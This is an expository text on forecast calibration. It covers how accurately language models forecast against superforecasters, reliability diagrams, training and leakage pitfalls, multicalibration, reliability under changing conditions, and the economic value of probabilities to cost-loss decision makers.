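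In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) asked two commercial systems for the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. One gave 7% after five minutes of work that cost $8, the other gave 8.8%, and an expert human forecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but systems that use similar models and draw on the same websites can make the same errors.

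### How accurate are the forecasts?

The main comparison of language models with human forecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when forecasters submit their probabilities (*ForecastBench*, 2024). Each round now has 500 questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting sites and half about data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

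In October 2025, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the observed one would be common if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14–0.16. These tests do not prove equality, since they could miss a small but real difference.

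The human benchmark is also old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) notes that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their data questions had been scored. The AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on an adjustment for difficulty. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that improving AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from a fixed date. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

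People and machines compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which has new questions each week and offers $5,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the summer season with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588, and that bots held five of the top ten places. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second in September. De Neufville, who works with a company that enters such contests, considers them closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

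Metaculus's FutureEval is a stricter test. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots, which Metaculus selects using questions that the professionals do not answer. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, the two teams shared 99 of the tournament's 297 scored questions. For each question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability of the actual outcome / professionals' probability of it)

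The bots' score relative to professional forecasters is the difference between two logarithmic scores, so zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots averaged −0.26 in summer 2026, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability about 0.3% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.935). The bots had averaged −1.25 in the spring and −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, when their probabilities were about 18% lower than the professionals'. The professionals still had an edge as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot.

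A tie on any of these scores could hide a team that has better information but is overconfident.

### What the reliability diagrams show

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, one of the largest published tests of reliability, which uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Kalshi traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. The researchers gave 23 models the same news and market prices for 1,367 events, and excluded forecasts made in the three hours before an outcome. The table shows some of the results.

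| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| o3 | 0.188 | 0.030 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 0.165 |

Llama 4 Scout had a lower ECE than the market but a clearly worse Brier score, so its probabilities matched the observed frequencies better but were worse at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. The most reliable model, o3, was not the most accurate, though its difference from GPT-5 is within the margin of error. DeepSeek-R1 would have scored better by answering 50% every time. Its reliability diagram was similar to o3's in the middle, but o3 was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%, and DeepSeek-R1 did much worse in those ranges.

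These models could see the market price, so some of their reliability may come from the traders. The results also depend heavily on sport, which accounted for 76% of the events.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident, especially about events they rated as likely. GPT-4.1's forecasts were close to the observed frequencies up to about 70%, but above that, events happened far less often than it predicted.

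Nel tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions, giving them only the question and the rules for settling it. The study reports an ECE of 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.28–0.40 for the other four, but the higher values are misleading. The prompt asked for a yes or no and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, yet only one of its 300 probabilities was below 50%. It was evidently stating its confidence in its answer instead, so a confident and correct "no" counted as a serious error. The other three high-ECE models show the same pattern to varying degrees.

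A fairer check compares each model's average confidence in its own answer with the share of answers that were correct:

| Model | Average confidence | Correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points |

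All five were still overconfident. When their confidence was above 90%, they were wrong 15–32% of the time. The three models that the study lists as reasoning models have the largest differences, and Nel concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration, but five models from different companies are too few to identify the cause. In Metaculus's spring contest, higher reasoning effort improved the overall score for all eight models tested.

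Some newer models are still unreliable. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured how well models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which is easier to test than forecasting. Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 0.059, measured with a version of the ECE that smooths the data instead of binning them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an error of 0.115 despite a strong Brier score. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated confidence had little relationship to its accuracy.

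### Training on resolved questions

Companies often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, with a program that rewards some answers more than others. Often the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this training harmed calibration on question-answering tasks. When they added a Brier score for the model's stated confidence to the reward, calibration improved and accuracy remained high.

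The same idea works for events once their outcomes are known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model on resolved questions and tested it on 1,265 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. An ensemble of the trained models beat leading models of the time on both ECE and a variant of the Brier score.

Training can teach a model to report distorted probabilities even when the reward is a proper score. GRPO, a common training method, generates several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. *AlphaBet* (2026) explains that this division can cause the distortion.

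For example, suppose events have a true probability of 30% and the model's two answers are 28% and 32%. Under the Brier score, the higher answer scores better by 0.056 when the event happens, and the lower answer scores better by 0.024 when it does not. Since 0.3 × 0.056 = 0.7 × 0.024, the two answers score equally well on average, and training leaves the forecast near 30%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both advantages the same size. The lower answer then has that advantage 70% of the time, so training pushes the forecast down towards zero. For events with a probability above 50%, it pushes the forecast up towards 100%. In effect, the division replaces the Brier score with the absolute difference, which is not a proper score.

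Correcting the probabilities after training avoids this problem. Developers can do this with Platt scaling or with a second model. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses a small model, trained on human forecasts from prediction platforms, to adjust a larger model's stated probability. The paper warns that the correction may inherit the platforms' emphasis on politics and economics.

### Remembered outcomes and copied prices

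The quickest way to test a forecasting system is to ask about past events, but the model's training data may include the outcomes. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model given a 2021 statement by the US Federal Reserve. If its training data include commentary from 2022, it doesn't need to infer that inflation will rise. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes outcomes stored in the model's weights from later information that enters through the inputs, such as revised statistics. Removing later information from the inputs does not remove the outcomes stored in the weights.

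Leaked answers can make an overconfident model look reliable. Suppose a model gives 95% to events it should give 80%, but it has seen the outcomes of three quarters of the test questions and gets all of those right. Its overall success rate is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 95%, which looks like perfect reliability. On real future events, it would be right only 80% of the time. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such leaks make it hard to trust claims that models forecast as well as people. ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and the Metaculus contests avoid the main problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

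Even when a question is about the future, a model can copy an existing forecast. ForecastBench includes a recent market price in the prompt for each market question. Dominus compared 527 entries with that price, and 442 scored significantly worse. After allowing for the number of comparisons, no entry was demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price.

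ForecastBench runs its own simple models both with and without the market price. On the benchmark's index, perfect forecasts score 100 and a constant 50% scores 50. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price would have scored 70.9. A copied price is roughly as reliable as the market, so good reliability on these questions is weak evidence of reliability on questions that have no market, where users most need a forecasting system.

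The number of questions can also overstate the amount of evidence, because many questions resolve together. The 1,367 events in Prophet Arena contain 72,136 yes-or-no questions. A championship with 30 teams counts 30 times in the ECE, although only one team can win. Different events can also share a cause. For example, one surprise from a central bank can settle questions about interest rates, currencies and share prices. Nel's 300 questions all closed within 46 days, so a few surprises could have affected many of them. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight when it ranks bots.

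### Forecasts of catastrophes

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a website that publishes language models' forecasts of disasters and takes the median of four leading models. At launch, the median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. A panel of human experts had answered similar questions with 0.3% and 2%.

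Checking such small probabilities takes a very long record of outcomes, and no such record exists for global catastrophes. Among 1,000 independent questions, we would expect about 3 events if forecasts of 0.3% were reliable and about 10 if forecasts of 1% were. If we chose 1% whenever six or more events occurred and 0.3% otherwise, we would be wrong about 8% of the time when the true rate was 0.3% and 7% of the time when it was 1%. With 100 questions, the most likely result at 0.3% is no events, which would also happen 37% of the time at 1%. Telling 0.3% from 0.47% with similar confidence would take more than 10,000 questions.

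Success in forecasting contests does not show that a system's probabilities for rare events are reliable. If the true probability is 0.3%, a forecast of 1% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.007², or about 0.00005. In October 2025, the difference in Brier score between the best model and the superforecasters was 400 times larger. A system could therefore match superforecasters on ForecastBench and still overstate rare risks threefold. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, which provides some evidence about low probabilities, but only for ordinary events with news coverage and a market price.

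Forecasts of AI progress may also be biased. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year, and it did. One such miss proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias. Some experts dispute that there is a problem, but if there is, risk forecasts that depend on how fast AI improves could have the same bias.

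These forecasts may still be worth using, because anyone planning for a catastrophe has to assume some probability, and human estimates have no record to check either. Language models can answer the same questions repeatedly, for many dates and levels of harm, and update as news arrives. The ratio between two of a model's forecasts may also be more reliable than the forecasts themselves. If a model overstates every risk threefold, for example, the ratio is still correct. The Outlook's models raised their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42 when told to assume faster AI progress over the next six months, but it is unknown whether their errors cancel in this way.

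### Conditional forecasts

The forecast that assumes faster AI progress is conditional: it gives the probability of one event if another happens. Conditional forecasts are attractive to policymakers, who can use them to compare the likely results of different choices. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested language models on conditional forecasts around late 2025 and found that the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the models had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute was working on a new test.

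A track record of conditional forecasts grows slowly, because we can score a forecast only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, 1,000 questions will yield about 100 forecasts we can score. If a policy is rejected, we can never score the forecasts of what it would have done.

A reliable conditional forecast can also mislead people about cause and effect. Alexander's example is a forecast of the economy if the Democrats win an election. A bad economy might help them win and then continue afterwards, so the forecast could correctly link their victory with a bad economy even if their policies had no effect on it. To measure whether models can distinguish causation from correlation, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the outcomes.

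## Does reliability hold for every group and when conditions change?

Reliability is an average over the cases we choose to check. Suppose a network gives two cities a 50% chance of rain every day, and it rains on 80% of days in one city and 20% in the other. The forecasts are perfectly reliable across the two cities combined, but they are off by 30 percentage points in each city.

Test sets usually mix cases in this way. Horat and Lerch pooled forecasts from all land outside Antarctica in their calibration simplices, so a diagram could show good calibration even if the forecasts were too high in one region and too low in another.

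### Reliability within groups

Forecasts are reliable within a group if the usual definition holds for that group's cases alone:

P(event | forecast = p and case in group) = p

The group might be a season, a region or patients over 65, but a forecaster must be able to identify it in advance. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an example like this one. Suppose the forecast chance of rain is always 80% in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on exactly 8 days out of 10 in the first and 2 out of 10 in the second. Nobody could have told beforehand which days would be dry, so the first city's mayor could not fairly fault the forecasts for giving her dry days an 80% chance of rain when the other city's dry days got 20%.

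Recalibrating each group separately works if the groups are large and don't overlap, but it can fail when they do overlap. Suppose a hospital gives every patient a 30% risk of complications. Half the patients are over 65, and half of each age group attend a particular clinic. The true risk is 60% for older patients at the clinic and 20% for everyone else, which averages 30%. Recalibrating on either older patients or clinic patients raises that group's forecast to 40%, which is still too low for older patients at the clinic.

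Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be reliable, within some tolerance, in every group on a list at the same time. Their algorithm searches for a group and a forecast value where the observed frequency is too far from the forecast, corrects those cases, and repeats until it finds no more. In the hospital, it could go like this:

1. Older patients' forecasts rise to 40%, and younger patients' forecasts fall to 20%.
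2. Among the clinic's patients, those with a forecast of 40% have a risk of 60%, so their forecasts rise to 60%.
3. The older patients still at 40% are now all from outside the clinic. Their risk is 20%, so their forecasts fall to 20%.

Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of patients affected times the squared size of the change, so the process has to end. Here the score falls from 0.21 to 0.20, then 0.19, then 0.18. The original forecasts were already reliable overall, so the whole improvement is in resolution. Unlike relabelling, multicalibration can add resolution because it also uses the patients' age and clinic.

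### Small groups and unnamed groups

To be reliable in every possible group, a model would have to predict the true probability for every case. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require reliability only in sufficiently large groups defined by simple rules, such as combinations of four attributes or small decision trees.

Someone still has to choose the list of groups, and people often struggle to do so. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used at Meta that needs only a list of input features. It fits decision trees to the outcomes, using the features and the model's current forecast as inputs, so the trees can find regions where the forecasts are wrong and correct them. It repeats this with the corrected forecasts until the loss on validation data gets worse.

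On 11 public data sets, the method reduced a measure of the worst group's miscalibration by 56% on average. Isotonic regression reduced it by 10%, and the original multicalibration algorithm by 1%. The starting model was a simple logistic regression, so some of the gain probably came from patterns that any more flexible model would have captured. The results at Meta are more convincing because 27 of the models there already used decision trees and Platt scaling. In live tests, the method significantly improved 24 of them.

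No method can make forecasts reliable for a group that the inputs don't identify. If the hospital doesn't record which clinic a patient attends, its older patients all have the same inputs, and 40% is the best available forecast for them.

Reliability is hard to measure in small groups, even when we can name them. With 10,000 cases, a group that makes up 2% of them has 200, or 20 in each of ten equally filled bins, which is too few for a precise estimate. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 1,000 groups and ten bins each, about 500 of the 10,000 group-bin combinations would fail a test at the 5% level by chance.

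The usual measure of multicalibration error, like the ECE, can hide errors that affect few cases. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) points out that a small group with a large error can add very little to the measure.

Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, notes that for a finite list of groups, the number of cases needed for multicalibration grows with the cube of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many cases. He also proves that, for some families of groups, computing the error of an existing model is harder than training a new multicalibrated one, which is a problem for a regulator who has to check someone else's forecasts. Multicalibration also gets harder with more categories, and *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) calls full multicalibration practically infeasible with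 more than a few.

### When the base rate changes

The cases that arise after a network goes into use are also a group, and nobody can check them in advance. If only the base rate has changed, we can correct the forecasts with the odds formula that undoes a weighted loss:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose the base rate falls from 10% to 5%. The base-rate odds fall from 0.111 to 0.053, so we multiply every forecast's odds by 0.47. A 30% forecast has odds of 0.43, which become 0.20, or a probability of about 17%. A 90% forecast falls only to 81%, whereas simply halving the probability would wrongly give 45%.

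The formula assumes that events have become rarer but that the inputs before events, and those before non-events, look the same as they used to. The forecasts then keep their order, and the ROC area stays the same apart from chance. A clear drop in the ROC area therefore suggests that something besides the base rate has changed.

We also need to know why the base rate fell. If large, complex sunspot groups become rarer but each is as likely to flare as before, a network that measures sunspots will already give lower forecasts on average. Applying the formula as well would count the change twice.

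### When the inputs change their meaning

Suppose a satellite's sensor ages and measures everything as dimmer than it is. Active regions that used to get a forecast of 60% now get 30%, but they still flare 60% of the time. The base rate hasn't changed, so the formula leaves these forecasts as they are. Even when the base rate does change, multiplying all the odds by one number can't correct errors that depend on the inputs. To correct those, we need newly observed outcomes and perhaps a new network.

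Temperature scaling has a similar weakness, because it learns one number from past cases. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of how well such methods work when conditions change. They applied 80 distortions, such as blur at five intensities, to the test images of two well-known collections. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on slightly distorted images, but the ECE rose significantly as the distortion grew. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked better for strong distortions, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

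Newer networks have the same problem. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image-processing networks on satellite pictures. About half had been trained on satellite or aerial images, and most of the rest on ordinary photographs. They fitted a small classifier to each network's output, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur to the test pictures. At the middle of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and almost all the networks became overconfident. The table shows the effect of temperature scaling, fitted to 400 clear pictures, at that cloud level.

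| Networks trained on | ECE under cloud, uncorrected | ECE under cloud, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.241 | 0.251 |

On clear pictures, both groups had an uncorrected ECE below 0.04. Calibration on clear pictures barely predicted which networks would be best calibrated under cloud. Under thick cloud, refusing to answer in the least confident 10% of cases hardly helped, because the networks made many of their errors with high confidence. Switching to a classifier based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear pictures.

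*Beyond Overconfidence* found that recalibrated networks could be less reliable than uncorrected ones when conditions changed severely. One possible reason is that recent networks are underconfident on familiar data, so recalibration makes their forecasts more extreme. This makes them less reliable on unfamiliar data if the networks become overconfident there.

Artificially damaged images may be a poor guide to real changes. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested 420 models on eight tasks with real changes, such as a different hospital scanner or wildlife cameras in new places. For single networks, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the data used to fit the correction was the most effective step for improving reliability under these changes, but it often made forecasts less reliable on familiar data.

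Averaging several networks improved reliability on both familiar and changed data. On familiar data, averaging first and then fitting a temperature usually worked better, as advised earlier, but on changed data it was better to correct each network before averaging. Correcting first makes the average underconfident, which probably offsets some of the overconfidence caused by the change.

All these tests use images, and most forecasters face more gradual changes than the abrupt ones tested. The results still show that good reliability on a familiar test set is weak evidence that a model will be reliable on unfamiliar data.

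### Warming and the solar cycle

Warming changes how often each temperature category occurs. Horat and Lerch divided temperatures into thirds using data from 2000–2019 and tested their networks on 2020. All their systems forecast "above normal" more than one third of the time, and above-normal temperatures did occur more often than that. This could be because 2020 was exceptionally warm or because the climate is warming, and one year of data is too little to tell which. Wilks had earlier noticed the same pattern in his US forecasts.

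The effect depends on how variable the weather is. Suppose two places have both warmed by 0.3 °C since the middle of the reference period, and temperatures follow a normal distribution:

| Standard deviation of temperature | Below normal | Near normal | Above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| 0.5 °C | 15% | 28% | 57% |

At the second location, which could be in the tropics, a forecast of equal thirds is no longer reliable, so it is too easy to beat. Someone who issued the table's percentages every time, with no information about the coming weeks, would have an RPSS of about 0.01 at the first location and 0.19 at the second. Horat and Lerch's global network scored 0.088 for tropical temperature in weeks 3–4, compared with 0.074 for the northern mid and high latitudes. Some of that skill may come from the trend. Removing the trend before defining the categories, as some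 researchers do, avoids the problem.

Flare rates rise and fall with the solar cycle, which lasts about 11 years. The base rate of 21% a day for M-class flares is an average over more than two cycles, so it is too low for busy years and too high for quiet ones. If we split such a record into training and test cases at random, both sets contain the same mix of busy and quiet years, so we cannot test whether the network's forecasts stay reliable when the rate changes. Test data should therefore come from after the training period, as they would in real use.

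Nishizuka and colleagues tested on 2015, the last of their six years of data, and describe this as a harder test than a random split. But six years is only about half a solar cycle, so we can't infer from good reliability in 2015, soon after the peak, how the network would do in the quietest years.

### Does continual recalibration solve the problem?

Forecasters can keep updating the correction by comparing recent forecasts with outcomes. The probabilistic bias correction used in the AI Weather Quest, for example, is refitted every day. Refitting keeps an error from lasting indefinitely, but the correction always lags behind the change in conditions.

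How far it lags depends on how quickly outcomes accumulate. Suppose an event's daily rate falls from 10% to 5%. After 60 days we would expect three events instead of six, but even at the old rate we would see three or fewer about 14% of the time. After 200 days we would expect ten instead of 20, and at the old rate we would see ten or fewer less than 1% of the time. By then the forecasts have been too high for more than six months. A shorter window reacts faster but also follows random fluctuations. Forecasts for weeks 3–4 add a month's delay, and we can observe a fault that appears only in winter for just one season a year.

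Monitoring the inputs is quicker because it doesn't require outcomes. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for unusual patterns in the network's activations, because its confidence is a poor warning sign. It is not yet clear whether this would make the probabilities more reliable. In their tests, the activations of the satellite-trained networks changed least under cloud and noise, even though these networks were the more overconfident group.

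### Reliable forecasts without any knowledge

With enough time, a forecaster can be reliable on average even if conditions change constantly and it uses no knowledge of how the outcomes arise. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998).

If a forecaster's method is deterministic, an opponent who knew the method and controlled the rain could keep the forecasts from ever becoming reliable. The opponent could work out each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. It would then rain after every forecast below 50% and never after a forecast of 50% or more.

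Foster and Vohra solve this by choosing the forecast partly at random, after the opponent has decided on the weather. In a simplified version, the forecaster uses only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a tally for each. If there have been two more rainy days than expected after forecasts of 40%, and one fewer after forecasts of 50%, the forecaster now says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain would worsen the tally for 40% but improve the one for 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these probabilities, the two effects nearly cancel on average whatever the opponent does.

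If the tally for some forecast is zero, the forecaster can use that forecast. Otherwise, a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts must exist, because it can't rain less often than 0% or more often than 100%, so the tallies must switch from too much rain to too little somewhere between those two forecasts. Over a long record, the observed frequencies come close to the forecasts, and a finer scale makes the remaining error as small as we like.

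Passing a calibration test, even over a very long record, therefore does not prove that a forecaster understands the subject. The guarantee also covers only the record as a whole. Flare forecasts could still pass if they were too low throughout the busy years and too high throughout the quiet ones.

Resolution distinguishes this forecaster from one with real knowledge. Suppose wet and dry days alternate. Rain forecasts that stay near 50% will pass the calibration test, but they have almost no resolution and a Brier score of about 0.25. A forecaster who notices the pattern can forecast 0% after a wet day and 100% after a dry one, which gives a Brier score of 0.

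Checking groups would also expose the difference. It never rains the day after a wet day, so a 50% forecast is badly wrong for those days. The forecaster would have to use the pattern to be reliable both after wet days and after dry ones. Researchers have extended methods like Foster and Vohra's to lists of groups, but someone still has to think of including "days after a wet day".

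## When can a decision rest on the forecast?

A builder who hears there is a 30% chance of rain still has to decide whether to cover fresh concrete. The right choice depends on what the cover costs and how much damage rain would do, so two people can sensibly act differently on the same forecast.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss L that the builder would suffer if it rained. If the probability of rain is q, protecting costs C whatever happens, and not protecting costs qL on average. Protection is cheaper when C is less than qL, or

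q > C/L

The ratio C/L is the user's threshold. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this cost-loss model to work by Anders Ångström in 1922. The model also applies when protection only partly works. If protection costs 3 and reduces the damage from 10 to 2, the preventable loss is 8 and the threshold is 3/8.

Real thresholds are often low, so many users should act on probabilities far below 50%. Richardson cites published ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02–0.05 for orchards, 0.01–0.12 for the extra fuel that aircraft carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

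In the faulty 100-day record, it rained on 20% of the days with a forecast of 10% and on 40% of the days with a forecast of 60%. Suppose three builders use these forecasts, each with L = 10 (in thousands of euros) but with different protection costs. Their thresholds all lie between 10% and 60%, so all three protect on the 50 days with a 60% forecast and leave the other 50 unprotected. The table shows what they pay over the 100 days.

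| Cost C | Threshold | Original forecasts | Corrected to 20% and 40% | Base rate only | Perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15% | 175 | 150 | 150 | 45 |
| 3 | 30% | 250 | 250 | 300 | 90 |
| 5 | 50% | 350 | 300 | 300 | 150 |

At C = 3 the original forecasts lead to the right choices. At C = 1.5 the builder should cover the concrete on the 10% days too, since covering it would cost 75 and rain on those days costs 100. Leaving it uncovered loses 25 in expectation. At C = 5 the builder wastes 50 on the 60% days by spending 250 to prevent a loss of 200.

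An error in a probability costs such a user money only if their threshold lies between the forecast and the true frequency. Here that means a threshold of 10–20% or 40–60%. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which events forecast at 40% happen 20% of the time and events forecast at 60% happen 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2, but someone with a threshold of 50% loses nothing.

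### What a forecast is worth

Relative economic value compares a user's expenses with two benchmarks, the base rate and perfect forecasts:

value = (base-rate expense − forecast expense) / (base-rate expense − perfect-forecast expense)

The scale works like that of a skill score, but it measures one user's savings. In 1977, Murphy compared the value of different kinds of forecast for cost-loss users. Richardson applied the idea to ECMWF's ensemble in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1998; journal version 2000).

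The original forecasts have values of −0.24, 0.24 and −0.33 for the three builders. Correcting the forecasts changes these values to 0, 0.24 and 0. The correction stops the harm to the first and third builders, but they still gain nothing, because both corrected forecasts lie on the same side of each builder's threshold. To gain, they would need forecasts with more resolution.

Value is highest for users whose threshold equals the base rate. For a yes-or-no forecast, that maximum is the true skill statistic, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. For the second builder, protecting on the 60% days catches 20 of the 30 wet days (0.67) and gives false alarms on 30 of the 70 dry days (0.43), so the maximum is 0.24.

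Probabilities help more people than a single yes-or-no forecast, since each user can act at their own probability threshold. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall. ECMWF's single control forecast gave users with a threshold near 0.3 about 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, but users with thresholds below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. The ensemble's probabilities benefited a much wider range of users.

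The Brier skill score also measures value. For a group of users with the same potential loss and with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, it equals their total saving as a share of what perfect forecasts would save them. Palmer and Richardson (2014) credit this result to Murphy in *Decisions, decisions…!*. The score for the faulty record is −0.07, which is a net loss for these users.

The probability thresholds at which real users act are not spread evenly and tend to be low, so Brier skill can badly understate a forecast's usefulness. In Richardson's example of heavy rain with a base rate of 2%, the Brier skill was only 0.06, but the users who benefited most, who had low thresholds, got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

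### Murphy curves

A Murphy curve shows how a forecast performs at every threshold, with lower values indicating better performance. Dimitriadis and colleagues compute its height at threshold θ by adding 2θ for each false alarm and 2(1 − θ) for each missed event, then dividing by the number of cases.

At a threshold of 15%, the faulty record has 30 false alarms and 10 missed events, so the height of its curve is (30 × 0.3 + 10 × 1.7)/100 = 0.26. Acting on the base rate means protecting every day, which gives 70 false alarms and a height of 0.21, so the forecasts do worse than the base rate here. They do better at 30%, where their height is 0.32 and the base rate's is 0.42, and worse at 50%, where the heights are 0.40 and 0.30. The area under the forecasts' curve is their Brier score, 0.225.

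If one forecast's curve is lower than another's at every threshold, it is better for every cost-loss user and on every proper score. In the comparison of flare forecasts for 2016–2017, NOAA's forecast was better than the Korean agency's at every threshold. Trinity College Dublin's curve crossed the Korean one, and its forecast was better up to a threshold of about 30% but worse above 50%. The Korean forecast had a better Brier score than Dublin's, but a satellite operator who acts at 10% should have preferred the Dublin forecast.

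The choice of score therefore determines how much each user's decision threshold counts. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights each threshold θ by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

Forecasters can harm users by changing probabilities for reasons unrelated to the weather. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) describes one such practice at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. Over most of the tropics in summer, whenever the chance of rain exceeds 34%, forecasters raise the chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30%, which puts a thunderstorm symbol on the public forecast. If the true chance is 15%, anyone who acts at a threshold of 20% or 25% would then act needlessly.

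### Guarantees for users the forecaster does not know

A weather service or AI company rarely knows its users' thresholds, and a good Brier score does not guarantee that every user benefits from the forecasts. An example from *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows this when put in cost-loss terms. It rains on 50 of 100 days, and a forecaster who says only 0% or 100% is right four times out of five on both wet and dry days. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from forecasting the base rate of 50% every day. A user with C = 1 and L = 10 who trusts these forecasts pays 50 for protection and loses 100 on the ten wet days without it, for a total of 150. Protecting every day would have cost 100. *U-Calibration* proves that no single bounded proper score rules out such cases.

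Their alternative, U-calibration error, is the most that any user could have gained by acting on the base rate instead of the forecasts. The maximum covers all users whose gains and losses stay within fixed limits, including those with more than two options. If the error is zero, no user does worse with the forecasts than with the base rate. The faulty record has an error above zero, because two of the three builders do worse with its forecasts.

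U-calibration is weaker than reliability. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who says 25% before every non-event and 75% before every event, with equal numbers of each. These forecasts are unreliable, but their U-calibration error is zero. Over 100 cases, a user with C = 2 and L = 10 would protect every time and pay 200, the same as if the forecast were always the base rate of 50%. A user who knew that events followed only the 75% forecasts would protect only in those cases and pay 100.

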